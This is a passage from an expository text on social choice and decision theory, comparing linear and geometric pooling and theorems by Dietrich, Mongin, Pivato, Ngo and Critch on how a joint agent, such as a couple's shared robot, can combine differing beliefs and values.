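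Geometric pooling multiplies the couple's probabilities instead of adding them. With equal weights, it takes the square root of the product for each possibility and then rescales.

| | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Bob | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Linear pool of their probabilities | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Geometric pool of their probabilities | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Agent that starts at 0.50 and follows Bayes's rule | 0.50 | 0.80 |

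If the robot pools linearly and then updates, it reaches 0.80. If Alice and Bob update first and the robot then pools their new probabilities linearly, it reaches 0.72. Geometric pooling gives 0.80 in either order, because the evidence multiplies each person's odds by four and therefore multiplies the geometric average of their odds by four too. Alice's odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, Bob's from 4:1 to 16:1, and the geometric average from 1:1 to 4:1.

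Anyone who notices the gap can make money from it. Before the evidence, the linear robot would pay up to 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if the hypothesis is true, with a refund if the evidence doesn't turn up. After the evidence turns up, it would sell the ticket back for 72p.

Linear pooling still works if the weights change. The robot reaches 0.80 if it moves Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.32 and Bob's to 0.68, because 0.32 · 0.50 + 0.68 · 0.94 = 0.80. The new weights are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave in advance to seeing the evidence, so the robot has to remember those predictions. Dietrich (2021) notes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a rule whose weights depend only on people's current beliefs and values still violates Bayes's rule, unless it puts all the weight on one person's beliefs.

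Dietrich's version of the duel shows that a group agent's decisions can depend on whether it averages beliefs before or after learning something. In this version, the second gentleman doesn't mind dying and may have a superior weapon. A group agent that averages beliefs linearly is against the duel at first, with an expected utility of −0.75. By Bayes's rule, learning that there is no superior weapon should raise this to 0.08, so the agent can plan to approve the duel if it gets that news. But when it gets the news and averages the men's updated beliefs, the expected utility is −0.19, and it refuses. With geometric pooling, the expected utility goes from −0.74 to 0.01, and the agent approves the duel as planned.

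### The same probability for different reasons

Even when Alice and Bob agree about the odds, their reasons may conflict. Mongin gives an example with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Alice and Bob each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. How likely is it that they drew an even number of white balls between them?

Suppose both balls are white. Alice knows that hers is white, so the number is even only if Bob's is white too, and she gives this a probability of 0.1. Bob reasons the same way and also says 0.1. Anyone with a black ball would have said 0.9, so an observer who understands the set-up can infer that both balls are white and that the number is certainly even.

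Now suppose the robot can serve them a good dinner if the number is odd and a bad one if it is even, or the reverse. Both prefer the first plan and agree on its odds, so the restricted Pareto condition applies. A robot that satisfies it gives "even" a probability of 0.1 and serves a bad dinner. Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato named this problem *complementary ignorance* in 2020. The published version of *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) has an example in which three agents all give an event a probability of 3/4, though any two of them could rule it out by combining what they know. Pivato and Tchouante add that a joint agent who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition can already see which states each person has ruled out.

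Geometric pooling does better here, provided that the robot distinguishes all four possible draws.

| Alice's ball, Bob's ball | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, white | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| White, black | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Black, white | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Black, black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A product is zero if either factor is zero, so the geometric pool excludes every state that either partner can exclude. But if the robot's only states are "even" and "odd", the geometric pool of 0.1 and 0.1 is 0.1, which leads to the same mistake as the linear pool.

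Alice and Bob could also tell each other their answers. Each would then realise that the other drew a white ball, and both would revise their probability to 1. Mongin conjectures that no fixed number of such exchanges is always enough, because there are cases where another round would change people's minds again.

### What follows if the joint agent must update

Dietrich looks for a joint agent that is coherent both at a single moment and over time. He considers rules that take in everyone's beliefs and values and produce a coherent joint agent, and requires three things of them:

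- *Dynamic rationality*: when everyone learns the same fact, the joint agent's new preferences are its old ones updated on that fact.
- *Minimal Pareto*: if all the individuals have identical beliefs about everything, and all are indifferent between two acts, so is the joint agent.
- *Continuity*: small changes in people's preferences don't make the joint agent's preferences jump.

Dietrich proves that, when people's values are fixed, the rules that meet these requirements are exactly those that add utilities with fixed weights and pool probabilities geometrically, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If values can change, the weights may depend on them, but still not on beliefs. The theorem excludes the case of two states, where linear pooling also passes the test because learning a fact means learning which state is actual, which leaves everyone certain. If all the weights on beliefs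 are positive, the joint agent also updates correctly on a fact that only one person learns, as in the urn example.

His Pareto condition is much weaker than the restricted one. He conjectures that a joint agent can't both satisfy the restricted condition and update correctly unless it takes its beliefs from one person. If he's right, anyone who wants the restricted condition has to accept a joint agent that can't stick to its plans.

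Geometric pooling also has drawbacks. The urn example shows that its result can depend on how finely the states are divided, whereas a linear pool gives "even" the same probability under either division. Dietrich replies that a fully rational agent would use the finest possible states. He adds that in practice people change their probabilities when someone describes the possibilities in more detail, so linear pooling isn't stable either. Either agent can also veto a state by mistake. If Alice wrongly gives a state a probability of zero, the pool gives it zero however confident Bob is, and no later evidence can raise it.

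Geometric pooling can also be too cautious. Suppose Alice and Bob both start at 0.5, and each finds separate evidence that raises their probability to 0.8. Together, the two pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 16 and support a probability of 0.94. A geometric pool over just the hypothesis and its negation gives 0.8, because its weights sum to 1. Giving each person a weight of 1 would produce 0.94, but that rule overrides beliefs that everyone shares and so violates even minimal Pareto. Dietrich's condition is safe only if the states are detailed enough to include the evidence each person has seen.

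### When every member gains from pooling

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) also combine agents by geometric pooling, which they call logarithmic pooling. They want to describe a neural network as a composition of smaller agents. Each agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. An agent gains from joining a group if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

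When there are only two outcomes, combining two agents with different distributions provably leaves at least one of them worse off. An agent gains only if probability moves towards the outcome it thinks more likely. If one agent gives an outcome probability 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, the pooled probability lies in between, so the first agent loses.

With three or more outcomes, geometric pooling can raise every agent's expected utility. Suppose one agent gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and another gives 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. With equal weights, the geometric pool is about 0.918, 0.041 and 0.041. It shifts probability from the two disputed outcomes to the agents' shared favourite, and each agent's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360. A linear pool would leave the favourite at 0.90 and split the rest evenly, which lowers each agent's expected utility to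 −0.417. Lee and colleagues prove that under linear pooling, no agent can gain unless another loses. They compare linear pooling to picking one agent at random to decide.

For some groups of agents, there are no positive weights under which every agent gains. An agent may also gain from joining a group while one of its parts loses.

These results don't solve Alice and Bob's problem, because in this model one distribution represents both what an agent expects and what it wants. Bob can't expect rain and hope for sunshine, or agree with Alice about the forecast while disagreeing about the umbrella. So the conflict between separate beliefs and values behind the impossibility theorem can't arise. The results show when agents with a common favourite can reach it more reliably together, but they give no reason to think the pooled beliefs are more accurate.

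### Leaving the joint agent's beliefs open

Pivato and Tchouante think one theorem shouldn't determine both the joint agent's values and its beliefs, because how much Alice's and Bob's interests should count is an ethical question. The probability of rain depends on the evidence, and the best way to combine opinions about it varies from case to case. They therefore look for a Pareto condition that determines only the values.

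This requires uncertain events on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree. Suppose Alice and Bob are uncertain what fraction of tomorrow it will rain, written as a decimal. Alice thinks high fractions are more likely, with a probability density of 2x at each fraction x. Bob thinks low ones are more likely, with a density of 2(1 − x). How likely does each think it is that a given digit of the decimal is even?

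| Digit after the decimal point | Alice's probability that it is even | Bob's probability that it is even |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| Third | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |

The further along the digit is, the closer both agents' probabilities get to 1/2, although the agents still disagree about the rain. Pivato and Tchouante call this *almost-objective uncertainty*, a term from the economist Mark Machina.

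Their Pareto condition applies only to pairs of plans that depend on such events, and only to preferences that persist as the digit gets later. For example, the robot could book the opera if the digit is even and the match if it is odd. For late digits, this plan is worth about 0.5 to each partner, and the film is worth 0.6. Both partners prefer the film however late the digit is, so the robot must not persistently prefer the plan.

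Under some technical assumptions, including that there are two lotteries everyone ranks in the same strict order, this condition holds exactly when the joint agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant, with no negative weights. The theorem also covers people who use a set of probability functions because they can't settle on one. It avoids the problem of complementary ignorance because private information doesn't change the limit. If Alice learns that it will rain for more than half the day, she still thinks a late digit is about as likely to be even as odd.

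The condition does not constrain the joint agent's beliefs. If Alice and Bob both give rain a probability of 0.6, their robot can give it 0.05 and still satisfy the condition. Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate condition for beliefs, which covers only plans with two possible outcomes that everyone ranks in the same order. For agents who maximise expected utility, this second condition again leads to linear pooling. But the dinners in the urn example are plans of this kind, so the second condition brings back the problem of complementary ignorance.

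The couple can adopt the first condition without the second. They would then set the weights on their utilities by agreement or bargaining, and choose how to form the robot's beliefs to suit the case. In the urn example, they can tell the robot which balls they drew.

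## Joint agents without a single set of beliefs and values

The restricted Pareto conditions keep the robot coherent by letting it overrule some preferences that Alice and Bob share. A couple who won't accept that can keep the full Pareto condition and relax the coherence requirements on the robot instead. The smallest relaxation is to let the robot's values depend on the state of the world.

### Values that vary with the state

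Take the evening after the election again, when Alice gives the mayor a 0.6 probability of winning and Bob gives 0.2. Suppose the robot maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, with weights w_A and w_B that add up to 1. We can describe it as having the linearly pooled belief

p(s) = w_A · p_A(s) + w_B · p_B(s)

and a separate utility function for each state s:

u_s(x) = [w_A · p_A(s) · u_A(x) + w_B · p_B(s) · u_B(x)] / p(s)

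Multiplying the two gives back the weighted sum, so the robot satisfies the strong Pareto condition if both weights are positive. With equal weights, the robot gives the mayor a 0.4 probability of winning. Alice's share of its values is 0.3/0.4 = 3/4 if the mayor wins and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 if the mayor loses.

This robot plans to book the opera if the mayor wins and the match otherwise. The plan scores 0.7 and the film 0.6. Bob prefers the plan to the film, and Alice is indifferent between them, so the strong Pareto condition requires choosing the plan. The robot with averaged beliefs and averaged values would book the film.

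Mongin proves that such a joint agent exists whatever the individuals' preferences are. The agent has to satisfy only von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and under the strong Pareto condition it must maximise a weighted sum of this kind. He finds this solution unsatisfying because "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". The problem is that the pooled belief is only one way to describe the robot. Here is another, in which the robot is almost certain that the mayor will win.

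| Evening | Utility if the mayor wins (probability 0.4) | Utility if the mayor loses (0.6) | Utility if the mayor wins (probability 0.9) | Utility if the mayor loses (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Football match | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 4.00 |
| Film | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 3.60 |

Both descriptions give every plan the same expected utility. Any other probability strictly between 0 and 1 would also work if the utilities in each state were rescaled to compensate.

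Offering the robot bets doesn't reveal a single probability that the mayor will win. Suppose it can choose between winning a prize if the mayor wins and winning the same prize on a roulette spin. If the prize is a drinks voucher that Alice and Bob value equally, the robot is indifferent when the spin has a 40% chance of paying out. If only Alice cares about the prize, the robot is indifferent at her probability of 60%, and if only Bob does, at his 20%. The probability we infer depends on which prize we treat as worth the same in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, similarly trace a puzzle in Savage's theory to the fact that two equivalent descriptions of an agent can treat different acts as having a constant value.

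### When the values can be identified

In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a way to separate an agent's beliefs from its state-dependent values. They ask what the agent would prefer if it assigned specified probabilities to the states. Because those probabilities are known, the answers reveal the agent's values. Comparing the answers with the agent's actual preferences then reveals its actual beliefs.

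Suppose Alice, Bob and the robot all say what they would want if the mayor had an even chance. If the Pareto condition also covers these answers, the robot has to mix the couple's values in the same proportions in both states, because all three are now using the same probabilities. But its actual choices require Alice's share to be three quarters in one state and one third in the other, so the impossibility returns.

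The test matters in practice because the couple can't correct the robot's forecast without recalculating its utilities too. Suppose they think of the robot as having a belief of 0.4, and after reading a good poll they change it to 0.5 and leave the utilities alone. The robot still prefers the opera-or-match plan to the film, by 0.71 to 0.60. But at even odds, Alice and Bob each expect 0.5 from the plan and 0.6 from the film, so both would now choose the film.

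Some compromises are still possible. Mongin shows that when two agents' own values may vary with the state, the strong Pareto condition requires them to agree, for each state, on either its probability or their values in it. Suppose Alice and Bob both give fine weather a probability of 0.5 but disagree about what to do in it. Alice gives a storm 0.4 and snow 0.1, while Bob gives a storm 0.1 and snow 0.4, but they have identical values in both states. With equal weights, their robot can give fine weather, a storm and snow probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. It can then average Alice's and Bob's utilities in fine weather and use the utilities they share in a storm or snow.

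*Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* makes the same distinction. Dropping only the assumption of state-independence allows a continuum of compromises, but in general no compromise exists once the utilities are identified with a version of Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's method.

Mongin grants that a question about what someone would prefer with somebody else's probabilities may make no sense to them, and the economist Jacques Drèze objected that the method relies on what people say instead of what they choose. The couple could also refuse to extend the Pareto condition to hypothetical answers, since the robot will never act on them. That seems reasonable if they only want the robot to make bookings and won't ask it for forecasts.

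### Ranking only what both agents rank

A second kind of robot prefers one option to another only if Alice and Bob both do, and otherwise has no preference, so it violates completeness. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) gives axioms under which a set of expected utilities represents incomplete preferences. With two further axioms, the set consists of pairs of a probability function and an almost state-independent utility function. The agent prefers an option if every pair in the set favours it.

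The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested that a group should keep all its possible compromises open. It considers every pairing of an average of the members' beliefs with an average of their values, and it may choose any option that is best under at least one pairing. Under this rule, the group may sometimes choose an option that every member thinks is worse. Suppose Dick and Jane both prefer act F to act G by 0.005. G is better by 0.01 if the group weights their beliefs and values equally, and by 0.025 if it combines either member's beliefs with the other's values, so the group may choose G.

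Expected utility is linear in the probabilities and in the utilities, so a preference holds throughout Levi's set if it holds at the corners. A shared preference therefore binds the group only if each member would keep it after adopting the other's beliefs. The two gentlemen's wish to fight their duel fails this test, because a man who wants to live and expects his opponent to win will stay at home. Levi's rule is therefore closer to the restricted Pareto conditions, and Mongin reads a 1990 paper by Levi as an attempt to restrict the Pareto principle.

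A set satisfies the full condition only if every pair in it favours F whenever Dick and Jane both prefer F. Each pair on its own is then a coherent agent that satisfies the weak Pareto condition, so by Kadane and colleagues' theorem it must be a copy of Dick or of Jane. The only set that doesn't copy just one of them contains exactly their two original pairs.

The joint agent therefore has to be undecided about values as well as beliefs. If it had one utility function and a set of probability functions, the utility function would have to be Dick's or Jane's, and every probability function would have to be that same person's. *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos 2017) reports that Eric Danan and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2016. When they applied the Pareto condition only to acts with agreed odds, they got a joint agent whose utility is a weighted sum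 of the individuals' utilities and whose beliefs are a set of averages of the individuals' beliefs.

The robot with just the two original pairs never overrules the couple, but it doesn't help them much. Alice prefers the opera to the film and the film to the match, while Bob has the opposite order, so the robot can't rank any of the three evenings above another.

If a couple's joint agent treats unranked options as interchangeable, it can also lose things that both partners want. Suppose it holds opera tickets that come with a drinks voucher. It may swap them for football tickets, because the partners disagree about which is better. It may then swap the football tickets for opera tickets without a voucher, because they disagree about that exchange too, and this leaves both partners worse off than at the start.

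The robot could avoid this loss by refusing any swap unless both partners want it. Then whoever buys tickets first decides the evening, since the other can't get them exchanged. The robot could also remember the options it has given up, and never accept anything that both partners like less than one of those. That prevents the loss, but doesn't tell the robot where to take them. If the couple complete the robot's ranking in a way that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and the strong Pareto condition, the result is again a weighted sum, with values that vary with the state.

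### Better in every state, worse for everyone

*Statewise dominance* requires an agent to prefer one act to another if it prefers the first act's outcome in every state. The robot with state-dependent values violates this. It would rather have the film for certain (0.6) than the opera or the match for certain (0.5 each). Yet it prefers the plan to the film, even though the plan always leads to either the opera or the match.

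Ceron and Vergopoulos illustrate the conflict with two examples. One is the duel, where both men want to fight although their average utility is lower than if they didn't fight, whoever wins. In the other, a father can pay either for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study, up to a doctorate, for whichever child does better in the next test. Each child thinks they have a one-in-three chance of doing better, so they expect 8/3, or about 2.7, years from the second option and prefer the certain 3. But the second option provides eight years of education in total instead of six, whichever child does better.

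The Pareto condition supports the duel and the two shorter degrees. Statewise dominance, for a joint agent that weights people equally, supports no duel and the doctorate. Ceron and Vergopoulos think that neither principle gets both cases right. They ask for less: if everyone finds one option at least as good as another, *and* the joint agent finds its outcome at least as good in every state, then the joint agent must find the option itself at least as good. When the two principles conflict, this condition leaves the choice open. With some standard and technical assumptions, this gives the rule

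V(act) = γ · (weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities) + (1 − γ) · (the joint agent's own expected utility)

where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is above 0, the joint agent's own utility function has to be the same weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, but its beliefs can be anything. In effect, it counts itself as one more member of the group.

With equal weights, the duel scores 0.10γ − 2(1 − γ), which is negative if γ is below 20/21. The doctorate scores (8/3)γ + 4(1 − γ), which is less than 3 if γ is above 3/4. A joint agent with γ = 0.9 therefore forbids the duel and pays for both shorter degrees.

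This fits the two examples, but the fit depends on how confident the duelists are. The duel's score assumes that each man is 85% sure of winning. If γ is 0.9, the joint agent lets them fight once each is more than about 87% sure, although one of them must then be even more badly mistaken. The rule also provides no basis for setting γ to 0.9. It sometimes overrules a unanimous preference and sometimes violates statewise dominance.

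The drawback seems unavoidable. Ceron and Vergopoulos show that when people's values are diverse enough, adding either principle in full means discarding the other, unless everyone has the same beliefs. They report that Mongin and Pivato found similar conflicts in 2015 using only dominance assumptions, without requiring the joint agent to maximise expected utility.

In 2006, Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi resolved the conflict by keeping the Pareto condition and dropping state-independence in Savage's framework. Their rule resembles the case where γ is 1. In 2014, they studied people who are also uncertain about each other's preferences, and applied the Pareto condition only when the relevant events are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Ceron and Vergopoulos count the results among the largely negative ones.

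For one person, violating statewise dominance looks like a plain mistake. But for Alice and Bob's robot, the judgement that the film beats both the opera and the match depends on a fixed exchange rate between their utilities. The couple may see no reason to keep that rate fixed when a different one gives them both more of what they expect to want. The robot also does not regret its choice after the election. If the mayor wins, it still prefers the opera to the film, by 0.75 to 0.60, because Alice's share in its values is now larger. The father is in a different position, since he has his own views about what is good for his children and reasons to doubt their forecasts.

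### Coalitions and procedures

All these robots still maximise something or follow a fixed ranking. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wants to replace expected utility maximisation more thoroughly. His essay *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as smaller agents that bargain with each other and try to protect themselves. Ngo has in mind AI systems whose goals change as they learn, but also people who respect the wishes of their younger selves, and the United States, which began as a coalition of states. He adopts the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's idea that the result of a bargain needn't satisfy the independence condition.

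In 2025, Ngo applied this to agents that merge. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in exact proportion to its size. A robot that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. With equal weights, it is indifferent to how the cake is divided, so the slightest incentive can sway it. They could toss a coin for the cake, but the loser would want to back out. The robot also has to ask Alice and Bob for their utilities, and they can lie.

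Ngo proposes that the couple bargain over a procedure for making decisions instead of over a utility function. The procedure should be *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each of them does best by following it honestly. For example, if Alice cuts a cake and her partner chooses the first piece, she does best by cutting it evenly, and neither has to report a utility. For larger groups, Ngo suggests a prediction market to form beliefs, auctions to decide whose plan to carry out, and votes to settle values.

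One objection is that the couple can expect more from a robot that maximises the sum. Suppose their dietary needs differ, so that their budget buys two cakes for one partner but only one for the other, and a coin toss will decide whose cakes are cheaper. A robot that spends everything on the cheaper partner gives each of them an expected one cake, while splitting the money evenly gives each an expected 0.75. Ngo accepts that idealised agents would choose the robot that maximises the sum. But each partner would have a reason to exaggerate or hide costs, and the more expensive partner would have a reason to leave once the coin had been tossed. He is interested in agents that don't trust each other enough to hand over control completely.

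Independence makes such agents less efficient. One simple procedure on Ngo's list gives each member sole responsibility for some decisions, which can waste money just as the robot did when it obeyed Alice on Mondays and Bob on Tuesdays. Countries accept similar waste when they divide power among branches of government, and Ngo thinks independence is often worth the waste.

Incentive compatibility also excludes less than it seems to. By the revelation principle, anyone can turn a procedure that invites strategic lying into one that rewards honest reports and gives the same results, by building in the lies each member would have told. The condition therefore doesn't determine which procedure the couple should pick. Ngo leaves that choice to bargaining and has no theorem yet about what they would pick. *Coalitional agency* calls the idea speculative and lists unsolved problems, including why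 a later and wiser version of an agent would keep an earlier version's burdensome promises. It tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its predecessor's promises can hardly expect its successors to keep its own.

Ngo hopes that a group with these institutions would still have beliefs and goals in some sense, with market prices as its beliefs and the results of votes as its goals. But a group of two that always did what best served the winning values at the market's odds would be a coherent agent, so by the impossibility theorem it would sometimes choose an option that both members considered worse than an alternative, unless it copied one of them. Auctioning the right to act might avoid this, but then knowing the prices and votes would no longer be enough to predict what the group does.

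## Bargained policies that shift weight to the better predictor

The robot with state-dependent values gives Alice more influence if the mayor wins and Bob more if the mayor loses, so in effect it favours whichever partner made the better forecast. Critch proved in 2017 that weights shift this way under every Pareto-optimal plan for a machine that observes and acts on behalf of two agents who disagree about what it will observe. Critch and Russell published a second version of the result the same year.

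### Choosing a policy in advance

Alice and Bob choose a *policy* before they switch the robot on. The policy specifies what the robot does next, or the probability of each action it might take, for every possible history of observations and actions. The robot remembers its whole history and runs for a fixed number of steps.

Each partner has a complete model of the situation, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Alice's model specifies the states the environment can be in, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, how likely the robot is to make each observation in each state, and how good she finds each complete sequence of states. Bob's model has to share only the actions, the possible observations and the number of steps. The two models can differ in everything else, including which states exist. Each partner uses their own model to work out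 what they expect from a policy.

Critch has a larger case in mind, in which two countries decide whether to share one very powerful AI system or race to build their own. Critch and Russell also mention office software that a team controls jointly and household robots that a family shares.

### Betting a cake on its colour

Their main example uses the cake from the discussion of weights, which is worth 0 to a partner who gets none of it, 20 to one who gets half and 30 to one who gets it all. Here the cake will be either red or green. Alice gives red a probability of 90% and Bob gives it 10%, though neither cares what colour the cake is. In Critch's original version, they agree about the cake and disagree only about which tint the robot's sensors will report.

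If the robot always splits the cake, each partner gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 · 30 = 27, and so does Bob, so both prefer this bet.

A robot that applies a fixed weight after seeing the cake can't carry out the bet. Nothing is uncertain by then, so with weight r on Alice, it scores the three divisions at 30r, 20 and 30(1 − r), whatever the colour.

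- If r is below 1/3, Bob always gets the whole cake and Alice expects 0.
- If r is exactly 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob tie. The robot could use the colour to break the tie, but Alice never gets more than half, so she expects at most 20.
- If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake and each partner expects 20.
- If r is 2/3 or more, the first two cases apply with the partners swapped.

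Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one partner expecting 20 or less, compared with 27 under the bet.

The couple can still use weights to select the bet if they apply them to whole policies before the cake arrives. Each of the two colours has three possible divisions, which gives nine policies without lotteries. Five of these are Pareto-optimal. The last column shows the starting weights on Alice for which each policy has the highest weighted sum of expected utilities.

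| If the cake is red | If it is green | Alice expects | Bob expects | Starting weight on Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 | Above 18/19 |
| All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 | 9/11 to 18/19 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 | 2/11 to 9/11 |
| Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 | 1/19 to 2/11 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 | Below 1/19 |

The bet scores 27 for any weight w. The policy in the second row scores 29w + 18(1 − w) = 18 + 11w, which is more than 27 only if w is above 9/11. By symmetry, the policy in the fourth row beats the bet only if w is below 2/11. Alice could therefore have more than four times Bob's weight and the couple would still choose the bet.

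The bet produces a total utility of only 30 whatever the colour, while splitting the cake produces 40. If the couple shared any single probability p of a red cake, Alice would expect 30p and Bob 30(1 − p), and these can't both exceed 20. The bet therefore fails the no-betting test, just as the duel did. Critch and Russell count the higher expectations as an advantage, because these make a shared robot more attractive to potential buyers. Someone who thinks a joint agent should ignore spurious unanimity will see them as a shared mistake.

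### The proof

The theorem describes all Pareto-optimal policies, and the proof uses only basic facts about convex regions and probabilities.

1. *The achievable pairs form a region without dents.* Plot each policy as a point, as in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, but calculate each partner's expected utility from that partner's own beliefs. Mixing still works, because the robot can draw lots between two policies at the start and then stick to the winner. With finitely many actions, observations and steps, the region is a polygon. The five policies in the table are the corners along its upper-right edge.
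2. *A Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum.* For any point on that edge, there are weights w_A and w_B, adding up to 1, for which no other point has a higher value of w_A · E_A[U_A] + w_B · E_B[U_B]. The subscripts on E show whose probabilities each expectation uses.
3. *An imaginary coin turns two problems into one.* Suppose someone tosses a coin before the robot starts and never reveals the result. With probability w_A, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. Otherwise, the world works as Bob believes and only his utility counts. A single decision-maker who believed this story would expect exactly the weighted sum in step 2 from any policy. The policies that are best for this decision-maker are therefore the ones that maximise the weighted sum.
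4. *A single decision-maker can plan one step at a time.* By Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, a policy is best overall if, after each history, it picks the best action given that history and the choices that will follow. Here, the value of an action is the probability that the coin chose Alice times what she would expect from the action, plus the same product for Bob.
5. *Bayes's rule updates the coin.* The probability that the coin chose Alice is now proportional to w_A times the probability that her model gave to what the robot has observed.

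After actions a and observations o, the robot therefore chooses the next action to maximise

w_A · P_A(o | a) · E_A[U_A] + w_B · P_B(o | a) · E_B[U_B]

Both expectations are conditional on the history and the proposed action. P_A(o | a) is the probability that Alice's model assigns to the observations if the robot takes those actions. The robot's choice of actions is not itself evidence for either model, because Alice and Bob both know the policy.

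If the cake is red, equal starting weights shift to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for the other agent. Alice gets the whole cake because her weight is above 2/3. Critch and Russell note that the theorem also holds for more than two agents, with essentially the same proof.

### Two forecasts and a dark sky

Once the robot has seen the cake, Alice and Bob disagree only about who should eat it. The umbrella example shows what happens when they still disagree about the facts. Alice gives rain a probability of 0.6, Bob gives it 0.2, and they have agreed that his utility counts twice as much as hers. Before packing, the robot looks at the sky and sees that it is dark. Both partners had considered a dark sky 80% likely if it was going to rain and 30% likely if it wasn't. Alice had therefore given a dark sky a probability of 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.6, and the same calculation for Bob gives 0.4.

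| After the dark sky | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Expected utility of packing the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 2 | 5.6 |
| Starting weight | 1 | 2 |
| Starting weight times probability of a dark sky | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With the new weights, packing scores 0.6 · 5 + 0.8 · 4 = 6.2 and leaving scores 5.68, so the robot packs the umbrella. With the original weights, packing would score 13 and leaving 13.2.

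The example illustrates both consequences Critch draws from the formula. First, the robot uses each partner's own beliefs to judge what is good for that partner, without calculating a joint probability of rain. Second, the weights shift towards the partner who better predicted what the robot observed. The ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's moves from 1:2 to 3:4 because Bob underestimated the chance of a dark sky. These weights apply to the couple's values, so Bob also loses some influence over whether getting wet matters.

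This made sense when the couple chose the policy, even though it looks unfair to Bob once the sky is dark. Leaving the umbrella at home under a dark sky would lower Alice's expected utility at the start by 0.6 · 3 = 1.8 and raise Bob's by only 0.4 · 1.6 = 0.64. Even if Bob's gain counts double, it is smaller than Alice's loss.

If the partners have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the common factor cancels out of the formula and the weights never change. The robot maximises the expected value of w_A · U_A + w_B · U_B. This is Harsanyi's rule, which Critch and Russell derive as a special case. The weights also stay the same if the partners disagree only about something the robot will never observe, such as whether its donations to a distant charity do any good. But in that case the robot still judges each partner's interests by that partner's own beliefs.

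### Zero weights and ties

The theorem allows a starting weight of zero, but as in Harsanyi's theorem, a zero weight guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. If Alice valued half a cake as much as a whole one, a robot that put no weight on Bob might still give her all of it. Critch's original definition of Pareto optimality permits this policy, because no other policy would be better for both partners. Critch and Russell use the strong definition, which this policy violates, yet they also allow zero weights. Requiring both starting weights to be positive fixes this. Because the region is a polygon, the strongly Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum with positive starting weights.

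Ties are possible here too. If Alice's starting weight is exactly 9/11, the bet ties with the policy in the second row of the cake table. Critch suggests altering the utilities slightly so that the edge of the region becomes curved and each weight corresponds to a single point.

### Why the coin does not refute the impossibility theorem

The imaginary decision-maker in the proof has one probability function and one utility function, but the utility it assigns to an outcome depends on the state. Giving Alice the whole cake is worth 30 to it if the coin chose her and 0 if the coin chose Bob. State-independence therefore fails, as it did for the robot that booked the couple's evening after the election, so this decision-maker is not the coherent joint agent that the impossibility theorem rules out.

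Before the decision-maker sees the cake, it forecasts by linear pooling, giving red a probability of w_A · 0.9 + w_B · 0.1. As it learns more, its weights change as a linear pool's must to follow Bayes's rule. Unlike a linear pool's weights, these weights apply to values as well as beliefs.

Critch calls the coin a fiction because no fact about the world corresponds to it. The coin links how the world is to what someone ought to want, even if Alice and Bob each keep the two separate. Critch speculates that people who feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world might be approximately following a Pareto-optimal policy for several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values. When one outlook predicted events better than the others, its values would gain weight, and the person might experience this as discovering that those values were right. The theorem doesn't support that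 conclusion, because accurately predicting the cake's colour is no evidence about who deserves the cake.

### What the theorem assumes

Alice and Bob must each know what the other believes, know that the other knows this, and so on, and still keep their own beliefs. If Alice suspects that Bob has seen the baker's order, she should treat his confidence that the cake is green as evidence and no longer want the bet. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two people who start with the same probabilities can't disagree once their current probabilities are common knowledge. Alice and Bob's disagreement must therefore come from different starting probabilities, not from private information.

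Critch considers this unrealistic when one partner has seen things that the other hasn't. Alice might then offer Bob some of her weight in return for what he knows. To arrange this, each partner could say what they would believe in response to every belief the other might hold, and they could then look for a pair of beliefs in which each is the response to the other. There may be several such pairs, and it is unclear how to choose between them.

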